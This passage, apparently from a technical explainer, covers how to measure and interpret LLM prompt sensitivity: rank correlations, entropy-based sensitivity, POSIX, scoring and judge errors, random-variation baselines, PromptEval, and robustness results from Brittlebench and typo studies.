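Averaged over the four models, the fraction is above 70% on WiC and every round of ANLI but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates do badly on nearly all the examples. It is worth looking for a better template for an application that resembles HellaSwag, but on a task like ANLI, most of the sensitivity would remain with any template.

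Sadrieh concludes that the effect weakens as models grow. The Qwen figures support this, but the Llama average falls by only 3.4 points, and the Llama figure for StoryCloze rises from 44% to 71%. Sadrieh also trained all the parameters of the small models but only a small set of added parameters for the 8B models, so size isn't the only difference between them. All four models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

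A high interaction fraction doesn't show that certain variants consistently suit certain kinds of questions. If every answer were a coin toss, most questions would have a large gap between variants, but the variants' averages would be nearly equal, so the fraction would be close to 1. Sadrieh used greedy decoding, which rules out sampling as the source of the variation. But when the model is almost undecided on a question, its answer could still flip between variants for reasons that have little to do with the question's content.

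Variance can be split in a similar way, without relying on the extremes. The 12 scores in the example have a total variance of 0.25. Differences in question difficulty account for 0.083, and the remaining 0.167 is the per-question variance. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness this way and add a third part for run-to-run variation. They treat the part they assign to prompt changes as an upper bound on the effect of those changes.

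*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also includes interactions in its analysis, and requires equivalent variants to use the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. If one variant asked for only a label and another for an explanation, the analysis would count the effect of the format as sensitivity to wording.

### Checking whether the ranking of models changes

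A person choosing between models may not mind if a change of wording raises or lowers every score, as long as the best model stays the best. Rank correlation measures this. For two variants and M models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [M(M² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two variants. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Hua and colleagues average it over all pairs of variants.

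Suppose the owner of the ticket sorter also tests two rival models. The first rival scores 75%, 25% and 75% with variants A, B and C, and the second scores 25%, 75% and 25%. The original model scores 50% each time. Variants A and C rank the three models in the same order, so their correlation is 1. Variant B reverses that order, so its correlation with each of them is −1. The average of the three correlations is −1/3, and the owner can't choose the best model without deciding which variant to trust.

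Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W is 0.11 in the example. When there are no ties, the average Spearman correlation equals (rW − 1)/(r − 1), so the two measures contain the same information. Mizrahi and colleagues tested automatically generated variants on 25 tasks and found strong agreement on only two. On 15 of the tasks, at least one pair of variants produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed.

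Rank correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. If four models score around 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, each score could vary by several points without changing the order, so the correlation would be 1. If the four were nearly tied, a single question or grading errors could reorder them.

Sclar and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring a minimum margin. They measured how often a model that beats another by at least 2 points with one prompt format loses to it by at least 2 points with a different format. For the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the probability of such a reversal was 14%.

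### Comparing the outputs themselves

Measures based on correctness can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another. The sorter might file Q4 under "support" with all three variants, or under "support", then "order tracking", then "support" again. The scores would be 0, 0, 0 either way, although the clerks would notice the difference. Comparing the outputs directly detects these changes, and some comparisons don't need an answer key.

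The simplest measure is the share of questions that get the same answer from every variant. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls this output consistency and uses it to check a more complex measure based on interactions between input words. In the example, output consistency is 25% if Q4 always gets the same wrong label and 0% if the label changes. Like the average gap, it doesn't distinguish between one odd answer in 15 and an even split.

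Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a finer measure for classifiers, which they call sensitivity. For each input, they calculate the share p(c) of prompt variants that lead to each class c, and then the entropy of those shares, divided by its maximum for C classes:

sensitivity = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

The result is 0 if every variant leads to the same class and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the classes. With the ticket sorter's three labels, a message that gets one label twice and another label once has a sensitivity of 0.58. The average over the four messages is 0.43 if Q4 always gets the same label and 0.58 if its label changes.

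Errica and colleagues used the measure to find a gap in a prompt. They asked Llama 3 70B to sort questions by the type of answer required, using 30 rewordings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when the telephone was invented. After they added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, correct answers to those ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They tested the fix on the same questions they had used to find the gap, so the gain on new questions about dates could be smaller.

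Their second measure, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that belong to the same class:

consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |p(c) − p′(c)|

Here p and p′ are the shares for the two inputs. The owner needs to know the correct classes to form the pairs, so this measure requires labels. When sensitivity is above zero, Errica and colleagues interpret high consistency as a sign that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout a class and that the prompt needs work. That interpretation can be wrong. Suppose Q1 and Q2 are both about order tracking and each is mislabeled "support" once. Their shares are identical and their consistency is 1, even though variant B caused the error on Q1 and variant A the error on Q2.

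For free text, where matching answers can differ in wording, the PSS works if a judge model gives each answer a quality score between 0 and 1. But it compares only the scores, so if one reply tells a customer to repair a kettle and another says to replace it, and the judge gives both 0.7, the measured difference is zero.

POSIX, an index that Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, introduced, uses the model's probabilities instead. The model first writes a response y_j to each variant x_j. The index then measures how much the probability of that response changes when another variant x_i replaces x_j:

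ψ = 1/[r(r − 1)] Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |ln [P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j)]|

L_j is the number of tokens in y_j, and POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. When Chatterjee and colleagues varied the template on multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B had an index of 1.1, so the probability per token typically changed by a factor of three. Paraphrasing the questions gave an index of 0.11, or a change of about 12%.

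Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two whole probability distributions, p and p′:

JS(p, p′) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ p′ ln(p′/m), where m = (p + p′)/2

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no outcomes in common. To apply it to text, someone has to decide which distributions to compare. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) compares them token by token, or averages them over all the tokens when paraphrasing changes the length. Averaging discards word order. Sadrieh calculates the divergence in two ways:

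- *Over the reference answer.* The model receives the correct answer one token at a time, and its predictions are averaged. This needs an answer key, and it can make a model look consistent even when the answers it writes by itself differ.
- *On the first token only.* This needs no answer key, but it shows only whether the answers begin in the same way.

Both POSIX and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure changes in confidence, which don't always match changes in the answer. Suppose one prompt variant gives "order" a probability of 60% and "support" 40%, and a second variant reverses them. The answer changes, the POSIX term is 0.41 and the divergence is 0.02. If the probabilities instead go from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%, the answer stays the same, but the POSIX term is 0.55 and the divergence is 0.12. Chatterjee and colleagues want POSIX to include such shifts because they can be an early sign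 of trouble, but these scores would mislead an owner who cares only about the label.

Because POSIX divides by answer length, it can understate the effect of a decisive word. Changing "yes" to "no" at the start of a 30-token answer, for example, may affect only one of the 30 terms. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of variants, so 21 variants require 420 comparisons for each question.

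| Measure | Needs correct answers or quality scores? | Needs the model's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, per-question variance, PSS and others based on the grid | Yes | No |
| Output consistency | No | No |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | No | No |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Yes, the correct classes | No |
| POSIX | No | Yes, for whole responses |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, first token | No | Yes |
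| Jensen–Shannon divergence, reference answer | Yes | Yes |

The last column rules out POSIX and Jensen–Shannon divergence for any hosted model whose provider returns only text.

### Choosing a measure

For a classifier such as the ticket sorter, the two most useful measures are accuracy and per-question variance on solvable questions, calculated on a few hundred messages with known labels. The owner can then use the interaction fraction to decide whether to look for a better template. Once the sorter is in use, new messages arrive without correct labels, but the owner can run a sample of them through several prompt variants, calculate the sensitivity of each message, and have a clerk label the most sensitive ones.

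For a free-text assistant, Reliable@k is the best starting point if users will act on the first answer, and Access@k if they can easily recognise a bad answer and try again. Both require a rule for what counts as success. The PSS with a judge's quality scores is an alternative when answers can be partly good, but the owner should also compare what pairs of answers say, since two equally good answers can give different advice. POSIX is worth computing mainly for developers who have the model's weights and want to detect shifts before the text changes.

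Models being ranked should all be tested on the same variants and ordered by mean score. The average rank correlation shows whether a single variant would have given a similar ranking. When models score within a few points of each other, the ranking should also include Reliable@k, because a buyer who needs dependable answers may prefer the model with the slightly lower mean.

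## Ruling out scoring errors and random variation

Scores can differ between prompt variants even when the wording did not affect the model's answers. The scoring program may recognise a correct answer after one variant and miss it after another, or the model may have answered differently by chance. A tester has to rule out both before attributing the difference to the wording.

### Correct answers marked wrong

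Hua and colleagues tested how much apparent sensitivity comes from scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, using greedy decoding. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were hosted (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multiple-choice templates differed in the introduction to the question, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested form of reply.

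They scored the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules, which depended on the benchmark:

- *ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond* (multiple-choice science questions). The program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options and counted the most probable one as its answer. This is likelihood scoring.
- *NarrativeQA* (questions about books and film scripts). The program measured how many words the answer shared with the reference answer. "Fifty years" earned half marks if the reference was "50 years".
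- *MATH* (mathematics problems). The program extracted the final expression and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the reference.
- *SimpleQA* (short factual questions). No fixed rule was available.

The second method used an LLM judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge, as the first three columns of figures show. The last column comes from a check by human annotators.

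| Benchmark | Rank correlation, likelihood scoring, four open models | Rank correlation, judge, same four models | Rank correlation, judge, all seven models | Questions on which Gemma-2 was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

On MATH, where the fixed rule was good, it gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96. So the problem is poor rules, not fixed rules in general. The improvement also wasn't limited to newer models. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8.

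Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for rankings than the seven-model figures suggest. On ARC-Challenge, the hosted models scored 94–96% and the open ones 83–90%, so almost any template would rank the hosted models above the open ones. Among the four open models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50, even with the judge.

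The conclusion doesn't hold for individual questions. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice sets and GPT-4.1-mini on the others. Correctness was identical across all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall. On the other 27%, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and the averages stayed stable because the changes cancelled out. (The MATH figure, 68%, is harder to interpret, because the few-shot examples changed along with the template.)

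One deviation in 12 is enough to break perfect agreement, so the 52% for GPQA Diamond doesn't mean that a typical change of template alters half the outcomes. A better estimate comes from Fleiss' kappa (κ), a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which Hua and colleagues also report. For right-or-wrong scores,

share of template pairs that disagree = (1 − κ)(1 − P)

where P is the agreement expected by chance, which is at least 0.5. The left-hand side is the PromptSensiScore from the previous section. On GPQA Diamond κ is 0.67, so the score is at most 0.165. On ARC-Challenge κ is 0.77, and if Gemma-2's accuracy on the 50 questions was near its usual 90%, the score is about 0.04. So two templates rarely disagree on easy questions, but they may disagree on up to one in six of the hard ones.

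### Errors that a judge forgives

A lenient judge can also hide failures. Suppose the ticket sorter passes its output to a program that accepts only the exact text "order tracking". After one edit to the template, the model starts replying "This belongs under order tracking." The judge would mark the reply correct, but the program would reject it and the ticket would not be routed. The owner should therefore record, for each message, whether the program could read the reply and whether the label was right. If an edit raises the share of unreadable replies from 0% to 5%, the application is sensitive to that edit, even if every label is correct.

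The judge is also a language model with its own prompt. In a small test reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models compared answers to ten questions, with 20 trials under each of two equivalent judging prompts. The preferred answer changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and found that the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

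Comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier than rating its quality, and Hua and colleagues' judge did it well. Its agreement with the students, corrected for chance, was at least 0.98 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. It was 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with one another only slightly more (0.69). Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini barely changed most results on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity therefore came from the choice of judge. Anyone who relies on a judge should keep its prompt fixed and have a person check a sample of its decisions from every prompt variant.

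### Does likelihood scoring exaggerate sensitivity or hide it?

Sadrieh reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about likelihood scoring. In the thesis, ranking the candidate answers by likelihood made models look less sensitive than scoring the text they wrote. The gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hua and colleagues | Sadrieh |
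|---|---|---|
| Models | Four instruction-tuned models, 7–9 billion parameters | Four base models, 0.6–8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh then trained on instructions |
| Tasks | Science questions with several options | 11 datasets on inference, word meaning, pronouns and common sense |
| Candidates | The options of the question, after templates that asked for many forms of reply | The possible answers to the task |
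| Alternative method | A judge that accepts any wording | Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the expected answer |
| Sensitivity under likelihood scoring | Higher than under the alternative | Lower than under the alternative |

The results are compatible, because each study compared likelihood scoring with something different. Likelihood scoring ignores the text that the model writes. It can therefore miss changes that appear in the text and register changes that never reach it. Suppose a question has the candidates "yes" and "no", and three templates give these probabilities for the first token:

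| Template | "yes" | "no" | "The" | What the model writes | Likelihood scoring picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 5% | "yes" | "yes" |
| B | 3% | 2% | 90% | "The answer is yes" | "yes" |
| C | 2% | 3% | 90% | "The answer is yes" | "no" |

Between A and B, the text changes enough to lower its Rouge-L score, but likelihood scoring gives the same answer. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can hide this kind of change, since the right candidate only has to stay slightly more likely than the others. Between B and C, the text stays the same and a judge would accept both replies, but likelihood scoring gives a different answer. That probably explains much of Gemma-2's 28-point standard deviation. One of the 12 templates included an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, so a reply that followed it began with the token "I", and the probabilities of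 the options at that point could be close to noise. Pecher and colleagues found the same problem with minimal prompts.

Changes in format can't fully explain Sadrieh's result, though. In the outputs that Sadrieh inspected by hand, the models answered in the expected format, and on one dataset they always wrote one of the two permitted answers. Even when the format is correct, greedy decoding and ranking can select different answers, because greedy decoding builds an answer token by token while ranking compares complete candidates. The stronger models were also close to the highest score that ranking allows, which leaves little room for their scores to differ between templates. Scoring the same outputs with likelihood, Rouge-L and a judge would show how much each of these effects contributes, but neither study did this.

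The scoring method should match how the application gets its answers. If the ticket sorter reads the model's text, its owner should score that text. Likelihood scoring is appropriate only if the software selects the label with the highest probability.

### Repeating the identical prompt

Even with perfect scoring, two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance, so the tester should first run the identical prompt several times and count how often the outcome changes. Differences between prompt variants are evidence of prompt sensitivity only if the outcome changes more often than this baseline rate. Alternating runs of the original prompt and the variants also helps, because if the provider updates the model during the test, the update affects both.

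How much chance matters depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance in models' output among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, and sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. A tester who took only one sample per prompt would have attributed some of that 34% to the wording.

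*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reports a correlation of only about 0.7 between constructiveness scores from before and after a change to the scoring instructions. Scoring again with the original instructions, as a baseline, gave about the same correlation, so the 0.7 is not evidence that the scores are sensitive to the change in instructions.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe a test for yes-or-no answers that needs no assumptions about how the answers vary. They asked two Llama 3.1 models three triage questions about each of 100 patients, including whether the patient could manage the problem at home. They drew ten answers to the original description and ten to each of four edited versions, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added expressive language. For each edit, they measured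 how much the share of "yes" answers changed, and compared this with the change after randomly shuffling the 20 answers between the original and edited versions. If the edit had no effect, the real change should look like one produced by shuffling.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than repetition alone could explain. Yang and colleagues then tested whether each edit had a larger effect than a harmless paraphrase, and 12 of the 14 effects failed this test. A study of prompt sensitivity needs the comparison with repetition to check whether an edit had any effect. A study of gender bias also needs the comparison with paraphrases, to check whether the edit's content mattered more than rewording in general.

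Each model needs its own baseline for random variation. On the question about managing at home, swapping the patient's gender changed the 8B and 70B models' answers by almost the same amount. Only the 70B model's change was statistically significant, because its repeated answers varied less than half as much as the 8B model's.

### Testing free text

Free-text answers are harder to compare because almost every run produces different words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, deal with this by comparing meanings. To test one variant against the original prompt:

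1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the variant.
2. Use an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate the similarity between every two answers to the original prompt. Call this set P₀. Then calculate the similarity between every answer to the original and every answer to the variant. Call this set P₁. If k is 10, P₀ has 45 similarities and P₁ has 100.
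3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P₀ and P₁. This is the effect size. If the wording has no effect, answers to different prompts should be about as similar as answers to the same prompt, and the divergence should be small.
4. Mix all 2k answers together, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with a divergence at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

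A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The 2024 description assumes that the similarity scores are interchangeable, but scores that involve the same answer are correlated. The revised version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), therefore specifies shuffling the answers themselves, as in step 4.

The test needs a reasonable number of answers. With k = 3, there are only 20 ways to divide the six answers, so a test that tries every division can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if the meaning changes completely. Testing many variants makes false positives more likely. If 12 variants have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of variants, which gives about 0.004 for 12,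 and collecting more answers to make up for the lost power.

A large p-value doesn't prove that the variant is harmless. The test detects only differences that the embedding model represents, and that model may give nearly the same embeddings to "repair the kettle" and "replace the kettle". In the 2025 paper, changes were also harder to detect in longer prompts.

In 2024, Rauba and colleagues paraphrased a question and recorded how often each model's answers changed significantly at the 0.05 level. The rate was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Gemma-2 9B. Their method is more useful than this ranking, since newer models have since replaced all those tested and the rates only weakly support their conclusion that more advanced models are more robust. A model that ignored wording completely would still have a rate of about 5%, the small Phi-3-mini did better than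 GPT-4 at 10%, and GPT-4's rate had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs.

### A worked comparison of two templates

When answers are scored as right or wrong, the tester can compare two templates question by question. Suppose the owner of the ticket sorter tests an old and a new template on the same 200 messages. Switching to the new template turns 12 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. The other 182 outcomes don't change.

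Accuracy falls by (12 − 6)/200, or 3 percentage points. To check whether the new template is really worse, the owner can use an exact sign test, which looks only at the 18 outcomes that changed. If neither template were better, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 is

p = 2 × [C(18, 0) + C(18, 1) + … + C(18, 6)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

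where C(18, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 18 changes. A split this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time by chance, so the test gives little reason to think the new template is worse. It doesn't show that the templates are equally good either. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1. A split of 14 to 4 would have given p ≈ 0.03.

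Nevertheless, 18 of the 200 outcomes (9%) changed. The sign test doesn't assess this rate, because it tests only whether the changes favour one template. To judge whether the wording caused the changes, the owner needs a baseline, which is the number of outcomes that differ between two runs of the old template. If that number is also about 18, the owner has no evidence of prompt sensitivity. If it is only two, the new wording probably caused most of the changes, and some customers will get a different result because of it.

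### Why the gap grows with the number of variants

The spread is especially affected by chance because it uses only the best and worst scores. Even if all the prompt variants are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed random variation, the expected spread increases with the number of variants.

The last column below applies this to the ticket sorter. If two runs of the same template differ on 18 of 200 messages on average, a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

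| Number of variants | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Expected gap for the ticket sorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.5 points |
| 12 | 3.26 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 7.5 points |

An owner who tried 12 equivalent templates and reported a spread of 5 points would have measured only noise. To avoid this mistake, the owner can run one template 12 times and compare the gap between its best and worst runs with the gap across the 12 variants.

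In this example, chance would also put the best of the 12 scores about 2.4 points above the true average, an advantage that would disappear when the owner ran that template again. Testing each variant on a different random sample of messages would make the scores vary more, because some samples are easier than others. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation for samples of 200 would be 2.8 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst of 12 variants would be about 9 points.

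### Estimating the results of many templates cheaply

Repeating every prompt multiplies the cost of a test that is already expensive. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 templates once takes 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates the scores of all the templates from a small fraction of these answers:

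1. It selects pairs of templates and questions so that each template gets about the same number of questions and each question appears with about the same number of templates.
2. The model answers those pairs, and the scoring program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. PromptEval fits a formula from educational testing, in which every template v has a quality θ(v) and every question q has a difficulty β(q): probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−[θ(v) − β(q)])).
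4. For each template, it combines the real results with the formula's predictions for the questions that the template didn't get. This gives an estimated score for every template.
5. It sorts the estimated scores to obtain their distribution.

If quality equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If quality is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. PromptEval can also estimate quality from features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons or an embedding of its text, so results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

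Polo and colleagues report the distribution as quantiles. The median represents typical performance, the 95% quantile what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5% quantile what a user with no experience of writing prompts might get. They tested each MMLU subject separately. For each subject, 200 answers were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, though the 5% and 95% quantiles needed more. On average, 200 answers were 0.88% of those needed to run all 100 templates on every question. With only two questions per template, simple averages would be 0%, 50% or 100%, and their spread would be meaningless.

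PromptEval has two limitations for measuring sensitivity. It reproduces any scoring errors, so a poor scoring rule leads to a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Its formula also assumes that a better template is better on every question. In the four-message grid from the previous section, the three templates had equal averages but failed on different messages, and PromptEval would tend to rate them as equal. PromptEval works well for estimating how average scores vary across templates, but measuring per-question variance still requires running several variants on the same questions.

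Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the spread was small, and Llama 3 70B came first with every template. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Part of that spread could arise even if all templates were equally good. The average subject has about 250 questions. If any two templates disagreed on 9% of them, with the changes equally likely to go either way and independent across templates, the expected spread across 100 templates would be nearly 7 points.

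## How sensitive recent models are

The largest reported gaps come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. Sclar and colleagues found that two equivalent prompt formats could give scores up to 76 percentage points apart. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the models' rankings changed with the wording of the instructions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat.

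### Brittlebench

Newer models still lose accuracy when harmless details of a prompt change, though usually much less. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open ones from the Llama and Qwen families. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The changes fall into four groups:

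- *Word-level changes.* Typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- *Padding.* Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the question.
- *Added text.* A persona for the model, an emotional phrase, or a paraphrase alongside the original.
- *Paraphrase.* New words, new sentence structure, or a free rewrite, all by GPT-4o.

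The table shows average accuracy on the unaltered questions across the six benchmarks, and the points lost under the most damaging change in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
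| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None (accuracy rose) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None (accuracy rose) |

For most models, misspelling a question hurt performance far more than paraphrasing it. One reason is that the typo setting selected about half the words in each question for misspelling. Another is that GPT-4o may have tidied the questions as it paraphrased them, which would make them easier. The word-level group also contains six types of change, while the other groups contain three each, so it was more likely to include a very damaging one. Still, the small effect of paraphrasing is consistent with the check on 262 prompts about small emergencies,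 in which four newer models showed no reliable shift.

GPT-5 is the exception. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten very different changes, from a space beside a punctuation mark to a complete rewrite, but padding changed its score by no more than a point. If wording caused the losses, some of the ten changes would probably have lowered the score much more than others. The losses may instead come from a difference in how the tests were run, which Romanou and colleagues can't rule out because they ran each prompt only once. GPT-5's loss under paraphrase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points.

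The losses from padding probably include scoring errors. The scoring program counted an answer only if its letter appeared inside a special tag. When the prompt included worked examples, putting quotation marks around the question cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.13% to 10.67%. Random guessing would score roughly 20–25%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. This matters for an application that needs the tag, but it doesn't show that the quotation marks changed which answer the model chose.

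#### Rankings and variance

A single prompt change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, a figure that excludes the commercial models. Many of these shifts in ranking were small. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and the average correlation after adding spaces around punctuation was 0.91. Correlations were lower after padding with quotation marks (0.67) or line breaks (0.63). Including worked examples in the prompt raised both to 0.74.

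Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in correctness between question difficulty and prompt changes. Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These upper bounds depend on the set of changes tested, and a harsher set would increase them.

Prompt changes accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty mattered more on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have now learned the material in MMLU and GPQA about equally well, so they differ mainly in robustness. That seems more plausible for MMLU than for GPQA. GPQA is very hard, so models may assign similar probabilities to several answers on many of its questions, and almost any prompt change could then alter the answer.

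#### Code and arithmetic

Some of the largest drops occurred when models had to write a solution. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models copied errors from the altered prompts into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. Because spacing can change what code means, many of these prompts were not equivalent to the originals.

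On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, padding reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.75% to 49.23%. Added text raised the Llama model's score to 65.58%.

The effects of prompt changes can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45 points, and the order of the changes affected the size of the loss.

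### Typing errors

People rarely mistype half their words. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested milder errors in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, putting one typo in each of 5% to 30% of the words. Each typo either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um" without misspelling anything.

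The tests covered GSM8K, HellaSwag, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on 1,000 examples from each dataset, using three random seeds. In an appendix, they also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but on only 100 examples per dataset. The table shows average accuracy with errors in 10% of the words.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Wrong key (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
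|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Fillers had almost no effect on the open models, so longer prompts were not the problem. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Swapped letters cut Qwen3.5 9B's score from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on BoolQ, where a reader can often work out a misspelled word from the rest of the passage.

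Part of the loss on GSM8K comes from changes to the problems themselves rather than prompt sensitivity. Among problems that the open models had solved before the letter swaps, 77% of answers became wrong when an error fell in a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information that the problem gives only once. But changing "48" to "84" also changes the correct answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. The 33% rate doesn't have this flaw, and it is still high for errors that most readers would barely notice.

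Errors also lowered accuracy more when they were in words needed to solve the problem. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when Zhu and colleagues misspelled those words, but by only 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, when they misspelled an irrelevant sentence of equal length.

#### The attention explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call attention diversion. A misspelling splits a familiar word into unusual tokens. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, and the unusual tokens take up a large share of it, leaving less for the useful parts of the prompt. With letter swaps in 30% of the words, the share of attention going to the damaged tokens ranged from 17% in Llama 3.1 8B to 53% in Qwen3.5 9B.

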